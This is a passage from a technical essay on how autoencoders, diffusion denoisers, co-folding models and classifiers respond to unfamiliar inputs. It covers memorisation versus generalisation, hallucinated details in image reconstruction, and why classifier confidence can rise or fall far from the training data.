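An autoencoder that compresses its input heavily can make an unfamiliar input look familiar in a single pass. In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) trained nineteen autoencoders on MNIST digits that differed only in the length of their code, which ranged from 2 to 19 numbers. They gave the networks ten sets of 70,000 images of random pixels. Networks with short codes turned these into images that looked like digits, while those with longer codes produced "generalized characters", which resembled handwriting but not any particular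 digit.

Internally, the networks responded differently to static than to digits. Agarwala and colleagues found that the Jacobian's eigenvalues for many of the random sets differed clearly from those for digits, even when the output looked like a digit. They inferred that the codes for static often lay far from the codes for digits. This evidence is indirect, because the Jacobian of such a network can change abruptly between neighbouring points, so different eigenvalues don't prove that the codes are far apart. But the different eigenvalues are themselves an internal sign that an input is unfamiliar. In networks with longer codes, the Jacobian also flipped orientation, as a mirror does, for about half of the images in most of the random sets, but for very few digits.

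These are doubtful examples of a return to a familiar case because static, like the clothing pictures given to a digit classifier, doesn't resemble any particular digit. The digits that came out also changed when the researchers retrained the network from different random starting weights. More likely, the network produced digits because a decoder trained only on digits, with a short code to work from, can produce little else.

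Someone deciding whether to trust the reconstructed digit would have no reason to suspect, from the digit alone, that the network had been given static, but a monitor with access to the network's internals might detect it.

Fumero and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a large image model pretrained on ImageNet. They had noticed in a digit autoencoder that noise and training images came to reach similar attractors by different paths. For each test picture, they therefore measured how far its path lay, on average, from the attractors of 2,000 training images. This measure separated ImageNet pictures from four other collections with scores of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A threshold that accepted 95% of the ImageNet pictures also accepted 26% to 30% of the others. The measure easily beat a simpler one based on distance to the training images, but this was a weak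 comparison because the simpler measure did worse than chance on two of the four collections.

Internal signals can also fail to reveal an unfamiliar input, because an encoder that compresses 784 pixels into a few numbers must give many different images the same code. If an unfamiliar image gets exactly the same code as a digit, every later layer computes the same values for both. Only the earlier layers, or a comparison of the output with the original input, could then reveal the difference.

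### From copying to generalising

Most denoisers in practical use learn from far more than 500 images, and with enough data they stop reproducing individual examples. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of denoisers on separate sets of face photographs, then had both generate a face from the same starting noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the networks produced near-copies of their own training images. With 1,000, the faces still resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated almost the same face, and it no longer resembled the photographs in either set. Since the sets had no photographs in common, the networks can't have been retrieving a stored picture.

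Larger models need more training data before they generate new images instead of copies. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) found that when the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 images, the share of generated images that were new rose from 34% to 100% for one network and from 17% to 84% for a larger one. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found the same effect with ordinary photographs. It also tracked spurious patterns, the counterpart of spurious attractors, which became common just as copying gave way to generalising and then became rare again. A stable output that matches no training image may therefore be an early sign of generalisation rather than a fault in the memory.

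Whether a model copies its training data also depends on how long it is trained. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) found that a model with enough capacity to memorise learns to generate good images before it begins to copy. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a network 4,096 units wide memorised more than 95% of its training data within 4,000 passes through the data, while one 256 units wide had barely reached 10% after 100,000 passes. Theory predicts that the time before copying starts grows in proportion to dataset size. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) therefore conjectures that in most practical cases training ends long before copying starts. If so, the 500-photograph autoencoder is a poor guide to what large image models do with unfamiliar inputs.

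### Ripples along edges

Kadkhodaie and colleagues used the Jacobian again to find out what a denoiser does once it has stopped copying. Their networks had no additive constants, which allows the output to be written as

$$f(y) = \lambda_1 a_1 e_1 + \lambda_2 a_2 e_2 + \cdots$$

Each $e_k$ is a pattern, $a_k$ is the amount of that pattern in the noisy image $y$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the fraction of it that the network keeps. The network removes patterns with $\lambda_k$ near 0 as noise. Both the patterns and the fractions depend on $y$. For a network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were ripples that followed the outlines of the face and filled its smooth regions. The paper calls them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases because their shape adapts to the image.

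The eigenvalues also connect copying with confidence. For the best possible denoiser, the Jacobian equals the covariance of the posterior divided by the noise variance:

$$\nabla f^*(y) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid y]}{\sigma^2}$$

When the posterior concentrates on a single stored image, all the eigenvalues of the denoiser's Jacobian are close to zero, so the details of the input barely affect the output. A denoiser that generalises has some eigenvalues near 1, so it can preserve features of a new face.

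Even so, such a denoiser has built-in biases. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained one on pictures of disks that varied in only five ways: two for position, one for size and two for brightness. The best denoiser would keep only five patterns, but the trained network also kept ripples along the edge and in the background, and with them some noise. When they scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way, the network performed much worse than on normal faces, although the scrambled images contained the same information. The bias toward edges and smooth regions must therefore come partly from the network and its training procedure. It may also depend on the architecture. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of these ripples in convolutional networks, but transformers did not appear to produce them.

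### Familiar patches instead of familiar pictures

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain generalisation by two restrictions on convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends mainly on a small neighbourhood of the input, and the network applies the same rule at every position. The best denoiser under these restrictions is again a weighted average of known cases, but the cases are now patches of images. In simplified form, the output for pixel $p$ is

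$$D_p(y) = \sum_q w_q(y_p)\, c_q, \qquad w_q(y_p) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|y_p-q\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $y_p$ is the patch of the input around $p$, the sum runs over every patch $q$ in the training images, and $c_q$ is the central pixel of $q$.

If the training set consists of one all-black image and one all-white image, the unrestricted ideal denoiser can generate only those two. The restricted version, with patches of 3 by 3 pixels, can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size.

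The theory predicts individual outputs well. After fitting the patch size at each stage of denoising, Kamb and Ganguli ran both their formula and a set of trained convolutional networks from the same starting noise. The formula typically accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in the networks' outputs. For a model that also used attention, which can link distant parts of an image, it accounted for 77%, compared with 48% for the ideal denoiser, which only copies training images. The theory also reproduces image generators' well-known tendency to draw the wrong number of limbs. In the late stages, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so each region can turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs the image already has.

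For such a model, an image is familiar if each small region looks like part of a training image. The weights still add up to 1 over the known patches, so the formula would pull an unfamiliar texture towards the nearest known one just as confidently as the receiver reads 10 volts as 1. An unfamiliar arrangement of familiar patches could pass through unchanged. For example, the model draws trousers with three legs, so it is unlikely to correct a picture of them. These are inferences from the formula, because the experiments started from random noise and did not test pictures of unfamiliar things.

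Researchers disagree about where the locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* presents evidence that it comes from the statistics of the images, in which case it need not be limited to convolutional networks. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) offers a reason why seeing less of the input helps a model generalise. A small region is compatible with many training examples, so the posterior spreads across them instead of concentrating on one. More noise and more data have a similar effect.

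Small patches can't be the whole explanation. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* proves that purely local denoisers must fail during a narrow stage in the middle of generation, when distant parts of the image have to be consistent with each other. Kamb and Ganguli also found that one of their networks, trained on faces, fitted a version of the theory in which each patch is tied to its position. This is probably because eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every training photograph. Such a network is biased towards producing an eye wherever eyes usually are, which may help explain how a model of human faces can add human features to a cat.

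## Reconstructing images and molecules from incomplete data

The denoisers described so far received a complete image with noise on top. Engineers also use denoisers to rebuild an image from an incomplete recording, such as a blurred photograph or a scan taken from only a few angles. The denoiser fills the gaps in the recording using what it learned in training, so the result depends on both.

### The inverse problem

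Engineers describe such a recording as

$$y = Ax + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the unknown image, $y$ is the measurement, and $A$ is a known rule for how the instrument turns one into the other. For a blurred photograph, $A$ averages neighbouring pixels. For a partly covered one, it deletes the covered pixels. Working back from $y$ to $x$ is called an inverse problem.

Many images often fit the same measurement. Suppose an instrument records only the average brightness of two pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reads 0.5. The pixels could be 0.5 and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.1 and 0.9. All of these fit exactly, so reducing the noise wouldn't rule any of them out, and the choice among them depends entirely on the prior. A model trained on high-contrast pictures would pick 0.1 and 0.9, and checking that answer against the measurement wouldn't reveal an error.

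### Diffusion posterior sampling

Diffusion posterior sampling, or DPS, is a standard way to solve inverse problems with a diffusion model. It starts from pure noise and repeats three operations, often a thousand times:

1. The denoiser uses Tweedie's formula to estimate the clean image $\hat{x}_0$ from the current noisy image $x_t$.
2. The program applies $A$ to that estimate, which gives the recording the instrument would have made of it, and compares this with the real measurement $y$.
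3. The program takes an ordinary denoising step, then shifts the result in the direction that reduces the mismatch.

In symbols,

$$x_{t-1} = \text{denoising step}(x_t) - \zeta\,\nabla_{x_t}\|y - A\hat{x}_0(x_t)\|^2$$

where $\zeta$ sets the size of the correction. An exact correction would average over every clean image that $x_t$ might have come from. Nobody can compute that average for real images, so DPS uses the single estimate $\hat{x}_0$, as if the denoiser were certain of it.

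*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) analyses diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) as two alternating steps. The first moves the image towards those the prior favours, and the second moves it towards the measurement. The first step can introduce invented content, and the second removes only what conflicts with the data.

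The balance between the two moves is easiest to see for one pixel. Suppose the instrument measures a brightness of 0.2 and the denoiser suggests 0.8. If both errors are Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for the measurement and $r$ for the denoiser, the best combined estimate is

$$\frac{y/\sigma^2 + \hat{x}_0/r^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/r^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $r = 0.3$, this gives 0.26, close to the measurement. Setting $r$ to 0.05 instead gives 0.68, close to the denoiser's suggestion. If something covers the pixel, the measurement terms vanish and the answer is 0.8 for any $r$. Better weights can therefore prevent a model from overriding the data, but they can't replace missing measurements.

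### A face model restoring cats and cabins

*FB-GDM* estimates both weights from the measurement at every step, so nobody has to set them by hand. Its estimate of $r$ grows with the gap between the denoiser's output and the combined estimate. If the denoiser keeps producing a human nose where the data indicate fur, its output should get less weight. This resembles the receiver on the wire that estimates its own noise, and it has a similar weakness, because the method could in principle attribute the conflict to a noisy measurement and give the denoiser more weight.

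The experiment used a diffusion model trained only on celebrity faces. The researchers took 30 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, blurred each by averaging over squares of 9 by 9 pixels, and added noise. DPS put facial features on a cat and turned the roof and surroundings of a cabin into face-like patterns. Using the same model and blurred pictures, the new method kept the cat and the cabin recognisable.

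The paper shows example reconstructions but gives no accuracy scores for the unfamiliar pictures, so readers can't tell how many of the 30 went wrong. An older method, with weights the researchers had tuned on faces, also produced faithful pictures. A well-chosen fixed balance may therefore be enough, and the cat's human features may come as much from a poor choice of $\zeta$ as from the training set.

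The paper's tests on ordinary faces, which include scores, support that reading. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where a drop of 1 decibel means about 26% more squared error. On mildly blurred faces, DPS scored 28.79 and the new method, FB-GDM, scored 28.86. With a wider blur, DPS fell to 19.53 and FB-GDM to 26.76. In that test, DPS replaced the person in the photograph with a different face. The model had trained on faces, so the novelty of the subject can't explain the error.

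### A bedroom model restoring faces

The training set doesn't always determine what a model reconstructs. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* that a model trained on bedrooms can restore a face. They deleted 70% of the pixels in face photographs at random and added noise to the rest. They then searched for starting noise that a diffusion model, run for only three steps, would turn into an image matching the remaining pixels. With a bedroom model, the early attempts had the straight edges and box shapes of a room. These faded as the search went on, and a face emerged.

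The bedroom model's restored faces scored 32.76 decibels on average. DPS with a full-strength face model scored 31.98, but it used a different search method, which makes the bedroom model look better than it is. A three-step face model with the same search method as the bedroom model scored 33.78, so the wrong training set lowered the score by about 1 decibel.

Jia and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is a theorem about a simplified prior made up of $M$ candidate images, each with a little Gaussian spread around it. If the best-fitting candidate is clearly ahead, the posterior probability of all the others together is at most

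$$C M e^{-\delta m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of measured values, $\delta$ is the runner-up's disadvantage per measured value, and $C$ limits how unequal the prior weights can be. If 30% of the pixels remain in a 256-by-256 colour photograph, $m$ is about 59,000, so the exponential outweighs any moderate difference between two priors.

But the theorem doesn't show how good the best-fitting candidate is. If the true image is missing from the list, the posterior concentrates just as fast on the best-fitting wrong one, as it does in the ideal denoiser. The theorem explains why two models that weight the same candidates differently would agree, but not how a bedroom model comes to have faces among its candidates.

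Jia and colleagues measured how quickly the brightness of two pixels becomes unrelated as the distance between them grows. The curves for images generated by a bedroom model and a face model had a correlation of 0.9987 over distances of up to 32 pixels. So the bedroom model has probably learned something about small regions that also holds for faces, and the surviving pixels determine how those regions are arranged. This fits the patch theory of Kamb and Ganguli, but brightness correlation is a coarse measure and could miss differences between a cheek and a bedspread.

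The approach fails when the missing pixels are all in one place. Jia and colleagues took photographs of churches and covered a square 60% as wide as the picture, which is only 36% of its area. A face model filled the hole with something face-like. The approach also failed when they shrank the photographs by a factor of 16 in each direction, leaving just 768 measured values. The amount of missing data therefore matters less than whether the remaining data constrain every part of the image.

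### Informative data are not always enough

In *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026) compared diffusion methods with simpler ones, including small networks that learn only to penalise unlikely-looking images. They trained both on celebrity faces and tested them on pictures of animals. When they covered a large square on a cat's face, one diffusion method filled the gap with a human face, while the small networks filled it with a smooth blur.

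The benchmark also tested restoring pictures with randomly deleted pixels, so it can be roughly compared with the bedroom experiment. When the test pictures changed from people to animals, DPS lost 5.1 decibels. A method trained on general photographs lost 3.6, which suggests that the animal pictures are harder to restore. That leaves about 1.5 decibels for the mismatch, close to the 1 decibel that Jia and colleagues found. A method that searches over starting noise, much like Jia and colleagues' method, lost 6.6 decibels, about 3 more than the harder pictures would explain.

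A second test suggests that the prior can matter even when the data are informative. Denker and colleagues reconstructed slices of walnuts from simulated X-ray scans at 128 angles, enough to determine the image apart from noise. They trained the models on walnuts, human organs, computer-drawn ellipses or celebrity faces. When trained on anything other than walnuts, DPS and two other generative methods did worse than total variation, a simple formula that penalises changes in brightness and uses no training examples. A fourth generative method failed when trained on organs or ellipses but beat total variation when trained on faces. A network with about 10,000 adjustable weights, compared with about 80 million in the diffusion models, had a better PSNR than total variation whatever its training set.

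Denker and colleagues suggest that large models stay closer to their training distribution, but the comparison doesn't isolate size, because the large and small models also work differently. DPS's problems come partly from its correction step. Even with walnut training data, its reconstructions didn't become more accurate as the researchers reduced the measurement noise to zero, so it was failing to use information in the scan.

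### Plausible details that the data do not support

Jin and colleagues divide hallucinations in reconstructed images into two kinds. Some are visible artefacts, such as distorted structures, that a viewer can often spot without knowing the original. Others look reasonable but are absent from the real scene. In one of their examples, DPS added part of a pair of glasses to a blurred face. Human features on a cat are easy to notice because the viewer can tell that the animal is a cat, but a viewer who doesn't know the person has no similar clue that the glasses were added.

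A reconstructed image normally comes without a stated confidence, so viewers are likely to assume the instrument recorded any sharp detail. Comparing the image with the measurement may not expose invented detail either. When Denker and colleagues cut the walnut scans to 8 or 16 angles, the generative methods produced sharp internal structures that bore no relation to the real walnut. The small networks produced blur, which a user would recognise as a failure. At 16 angles, the image from DiffPIR, the best-known of the accurate-looking methods, had a mismatch with the measurement of only 0.63 times what noise alone would cause, so the comparison would not have shown that the image was false.

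Average accuracy can hide the problem too. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, built a measure that sets a calibrated margin of error around each small-scale feature and records how far the true image falls outside it. In tests on telescope images and ordinary photographs, models with similar accuracy could hallucinate to different degrees. The measure requires the true image, so it can help someone choose a model but can't verify the reconstruction of a new scan.

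They warn that in medicine, people could mistake a hallucination for real anatomy. A model trained mainly on healthy scans could also make the opposite error and replace a small lesion with normal tissue. In both cases the image would look good, so a doctor would have little reason to repeat the scan.

Mismatched models have also succeeded in medical imaging. Jia and colleagues cite 2021 work by Jalal and colleagues, who used a diffusion model trained only on brain MRI scans to reconstruct scans of knees and abdomens. This fits the pattern in the bedroom experiment. According to Denker and colleagues, data and general knowledge can usually determine one image in MRI with some measurements left out, while X-ray scans from a restricted range of angles leave several plausible images. However, a model that reconstructs a knee well overall may still lose a small, unusual detail inside it.

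Jin and colleagues tried to reduce invented content by changing only the denoising move. Before each move, their program shifts the image slightly against the direction given by the denoiser, runs the denoiser on the shifted image, and applies the resulting change to the unshifted image. On faces with a large square missing, people who expressed a preference chose the result over plain DPS in 91.9% of cases without seeing the original photograph, and in 91.1% when they could see it. The similar figures suggest that many of the improvements were visible without the original, so the test provides less evidence about plausible inventions, which are more dangerous.

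### Testing a prior on a black hole

In 2017 the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio dishes, recorded sparse data on the black hole M87\*. Researchers have used models trained on physical simulations to reconstruct images from these data. If the simulations lack something that exists in nature, the images may lack it too, and astronomers can't check them against the original.

*When the Prior Is Wrong* describes a way to check whether simulations omit something specific. A researcher proposes a departure from the simulations, such as an extra patch of bright emission, with a strength from 0 to 1. The researcher trains a diffusion model on images with every strength, then uses the evidence to calculate which strengths the measurement supports. This is a more informative version of the "none of these" explanation for the wire, because it describes one unknown in enough detail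 to predict data.

For M87\*, the inferred strength of extra emission on the four observation days was higher than in 89% to 97% of 64 simulated observations without it. The emission appeared southwest of the ring each time and could come from a jet of material leaving the black hole. The simulation-trained model didn't reconstruct it on its own. Methods that automatically adjust the model when it conflicts with the data didn't either, because the original model already fitted the data reasonably well. The evidence for the emission is suggestive but not decisive, since some simulations without extra emission scored as high and the four days show the same object within a week.

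The paper also reports an inconclusive test of whether the ring is elliptical. The telescope data change little with ellipticity, so even simulations without the added distortion often produced high scores. The method is also limited to testing departures that someone thinks to propose, and a poorly chosen one can improve the fit to the data while making the image less accurate.

### Molecules that stay in a ruined binding site

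A similar failure occurs in co-folding models, which predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with a smaller molecule, its ligand, such as a drug. The ligand usually sits in a pocket called the binding site. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of these models: AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main test paired an original protein with an edited version, whose binding site they had changed so much that the ligand should no longer bind there.

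Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They made three versions of the protein by replacing the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. The first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that held ATP in place. The second used phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky rings. The third swapped each amino acid for one with very different size and polarity. In a separate test, they left the protein unchanged and gave ATP a positive charge instead of its usual negative one, so the positively charged pocket should repel it.

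They also ran physical simulations of each case to estimate how often the ligand would stay bound.

| Change to CDK2 or ATP | Simulated probability of binding | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | ATP in the known site |
| Pocket changed to glycine | 0.42 | Much the same position in all four |
| Pocket changed to phenylalanine | 0.00 | Entirely inside the pocket in two, still biased towards it in the others |
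| Pocket changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | Largely the same site and position |
| Ligand charge changed to +1 | 0.00 | Little change in any |
| Ligand charge changed to +3 | 0.00 | Partly displaced in two, little or no movement in the others |

The packed-pocket and reversed-charge results are much clearer failures than the glycine result, because the simulations suggest that ATP would still bind fairly often in the glycine case.

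All four models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the pocket changes on MEK1, a protein none of the models had trained on, using a drug-like ligand. Three models kept the ligand close to its original position after every change. The fourth had failed to place it correctly even in the unaltered protein. Memorization of the CDK2 structure therefore can't explain the whole effect, though MEK1 belongs to the same large family of proteins.

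Masters and colleagues then made the three pocket changes in 285 protein–ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold3 on them. Whichever change they made, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold3 had originally placed correctly stayed in place. High confidence did little to rule out the error, since between 42% and 52% of predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100 still matched the original position, compared with 78% for unaltered proteins. But the researchers simulated only their individual examples, so some of the 285 ligands may really have stayed bound, especially after the glycine change.

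The researchers think the cause lies partly in the models' inputs. Most co-folding models first search databases for related proteins and known structures. Changing a few amino acids probably leaves the search results the same, so the network receives nearly the same supporting information for both versions of the protein. But the changes did have some effect on the predictions. Boltz-1 and Chai-1, for instance, predicted a favourable contact between ATP and one of the newly inserted amino acids, though they still placed ATP in a site where the simulations found no binding.

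A model that moves the ligand doesn't necessarily capture the physics better either. When the researchers added small chemical groups one by one to glucose in another protein, Chai-1 moved the molecule out of the pocket after the first addition. In the simulations, the molecule was still bound 81% of the time at that point, and only 6% after the second addition.

Some of the wrong structures had atoms overlapping in physically impossible ways, which a simple automatic check could catch. The predictions for the ligands with altered charge had no such overlaps or obviously unrealistic shapes. Like the invented structures in the walnuts, they looked sound, and it took a separate physical simulation to show that the ligands shouldn't be there.

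## Classifiers that must choose a known class

A classifier must pick its answer from a fixed list of classes, whereas a model that reconstructs images can produce something that matches none of its training examples.

The last layer of a digit classifier computes ten scores, called logits, one for each digit. A logit can be any number, and a higher one means a better match. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

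$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

Here $f_k$ is the logit for digit $k$, and the sum runs over all ten digits. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. Suppose a capital B gives "8" a logit of 6 and every other digit a logit of 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the probability of "8" is 403/412, or 98%. If every logit were 10 lower, the probability would still be 98%, because the same factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. An image that matches all ten digits poorly can therefore be classified as confidently as one that matches a digit well. Bayes' rule loses the size of the evidence in the same way, so some detectors of new inputs use the logits directly.

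*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) expresses a classifier's estimate as $p(y \mid x, y \in \mathcal{F})$, where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of familiar classes. For the digit program, this is the probability that the image shows an 8, given that it shows a digit.

An engineer can make the classifier withhold a label when its confidence is below some threshold. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that this helps somewhat but doesn't solve the problem of fooling images, artificial pictures that get confident labels despite showing nothing recognisable. A threshold helps only if the classifier is less confident on new inputs than on familiar ones, and researchers have found evidence for and against this.

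### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a classifier's confidence can rise towards 100% as inputs move away from the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

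For all inputs that switch on the same units, such a network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers. Its logits are then linear in the input:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

The matrix $V$ has one row per class, and $a$ is a vector of constants. Different combinations of active units give different values of $V$ and $a$, so the network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions.

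Now multiply every pixel of an image $x$ by a number $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow, which moves the input along a ray from the origin. Once the ray leaves a region it can't re-enter it, because the region has no dents. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

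where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The first term grows in proportion to distance and the second stays fixed. With two classes, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$. If the gap is 0.5 at distance 1, 5 at distance 10 and 10 at distance 20, confidence rises from 0.62 to 0.993 to 0.99995. The receiver on the wire grew more confident for the same reason, since its log odds, $(y-0.5)/\sigma^2$, are also linear in the input.

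The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows of $V$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It holds for almost every direction, except those where two classes tie exactly. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, doesn't help because the gap between them still grows without limit.

However, the theorem doesn't require the winning class to resemble the input. The network is continuing a linear trend, which is closer to extrapolation than to returning to a familiar case.

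A pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white, so real pictures can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random images until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid pictures. When the researchers clipped the pixels back to the valid range, over 98% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. But multiplying random pixel values by 28 and clipping them sets about 96% of the values to the maximum, which leaves an almost blank white picture. The experiment shows that valid images can trigger the problem, but it is weaker evidence about inputs such as letters or unfamiliar animals.

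One exception is the radial basis function network, which builds its logits by adding up bumps, each centred on a training example and fading to zero with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each class gets nearly the same probability. The receiver on the wire uses bumps of the same shape but takes their ratio. At 10 volts the two bumps have heights of about $3\times10^{-18}$ and $2\times10^{-22}$, and their ratio gives odds of 13,000 to 1. If these heights were used as logits, both would be practically zero and each class would get a probability of 50%.

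### Why outputs often return to the average instead

Kang and colleagues found the opposite trend in networks that also use ReLU units. The more a test set differed from the training set, the closer the network's outputs were to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution. They measured the difference by how easily a simple classifier could be trained to tell the two sets apart. Their test sets included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of objects that the network had learned from photographs, subtypes missing from the training set, skin images from other countries and blurred faces.

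They also tested product reviews by unfamiliar writers, but kept only the reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so that test is weaker evidence about new text in general.

Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives, called features, by a table of weights and adds constants called biases. According to the proposed mechanism, the trained weights give large numbers for only a few combinations of features, the ones that training inputs produce. A new input's features match these combinations less well, so the multiplication gives smaller numbers. This shrinkage builds up over successive layers until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what the network would output if a late layer received no signal at all, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution.

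By the earlier calculation, confidence falls as the final features shrink. If the logit gap is half the size of the features, the confidence is 0.99995 at size 20, 0.993 at size 10 and 0.62 at size 1.

Another possible explanation is that unfamiliar inputs make all of a network's outputs smaller. Kang and colleagues tested this with networks that predict both a value and its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar inputs, as the optimal constant solution requires, so smaller outputs can't explain the whole effect.

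The exceptions fit the mechanism. When the researchers altered digits to fool a classifier, the features became larger and the outputs moved away from the constant. The same happened when they had a network estimate age from faces with added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. More noise led to higher estimates, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blur, which removes texture, moved the outputs towards the constant. If that explanation is right, the noisy faces are new inputs that the network treats as familiar, even though they look nothing like elderly people to a human viewer.

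The two accounts are compatible because they cover different inputs. Hein and colleagues keep an input's pattern and increase its size without limit, while Kang and colleagues, in their theory, assume inputs of limited size and change the pattern. The growth theorem therefore applies to measurements that can become extremely large, such as a faulty sensor's voltage. The return to the average better describes pictures within the normal brightness range that lack the patterns the network has learned. Neither account covers new inputs that contain those patterns.

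Hein and colleagues measured a digit classifier's confidence on familiar and new inputs. It averaged 99% on digits, 82% on letters, 65% on clothing, 49% on grey photographs and 46% on noise. When they altered the noise to raise the network's confidence, the average reached 100%. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of digits also accepted 37% of letters, 12% of clothing pictures and 0.3% of grey photographs. Some of the letters are unfair tests, since a handwritten O can be identical to a 0. Still, among the unaltered new inputs, confidence was highest on letters, which most resemble digits, and fell as the inputs became less like digits.

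Even a complete return to the average wouldn't make an ordinary classifier abstain, because a program that reports only the top class would still print a digit.

### Missing familiar features

In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024), Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues credit Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer with an explanation of these differences called the familiarity hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a classifier that seems to notice new objects is responding to the absence of familiar features, and nothing in the network represents novelty itself.

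A logit is a weighted sum of features. Suppose a digit classifier has one feature for an upper loop and one for a lower loop, and each adds 3 to the logit for "8". A capital B has both loops, so "8" gets a logit of 6, and if the other logits are zero, the confidence is 98%. A capital K has neither loop. If it also lacks the features of the other digits, all ten logits stay near zero and the confidence is about 10%. The confidence is low because the K lacks the features of known digits, not because the network has detected that it is new.

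The B also has a straight left edge, which an 8 lacks. That edge would count against "8" only if the network had learned a feature for it and given it a negative weight. Training encourages this if the edge helps separate one digit from another, but not if it only separates digits from letters.

The hypothesis predicts that the network will mistake a new object for a known class if the two share many features, and that a familiar object may look new when something covers part of it, since the covered features no longer contribute. If a picture contains both a dog and an animal the network has never seen, the dog's features can keep the confidence high, so the network misses the other animal.

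Lang and colleagues tested the effect of similarity on a large scale. They trained a network from scratch on about 210,000 photographs of 745 bird species, so it had no earlier training on the species they held back. They then measured how well its highest logit separated new species from known ones, with a score of 0.5 again meaning chance. For new species from the same genus as a known bird, the score was only 0.68. A similar network trained on 1,501 insect species scored 0.75. Separation generally improved for more distant relatives and was much better for other kinds of animal.

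Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a classifier confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one. Their example is a program that mistakes a dangerous new mushroom for a known safe one. However, their scores measure how much the logits of known and new species overlap, not how often the network was confidently wrong.

One exception to the trend also fits the hypothesis. Plants and fungi were harder to separate from the known birds and insects than other animals were, even though they are more distantly related to them. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appeared in the background of the training photographs, so the network may have learned features for leaves and branches.

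If shared features cause the errors, discouraging the network from using those features should reduce them. Lang and colleagues trained a version to identify each species while making its features less useful for identifying broader groups, such as genus or family. The score for the closest new birds rose only from 0.68 to 0.70, and the network became worse at separating more distant organisms. This result weakly supports the explanation, since a network can hardly recognise birds without using some features that many birds share.

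### Choosing the nearest class average

Heavy corruption during training can reduce a classifier to an even simpler rule. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced random pixels in training images with noise but kept the correct labels. They used three sets of small images, showing digits, clothing and Japanese characters. People can hardly recognise the training images when 80% of the pixels are replaced, but networks trained on them classified clean test images with about 70% accuracy or more on all three sets, compared with 10% for chance.

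The researchers expected to find a complicated way of removing noise. Instead, they showed mathematically that when nearly all the pixels are noise, a very wide network chooses the class $i$ with the largest value of

$$x \cdot (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})$$

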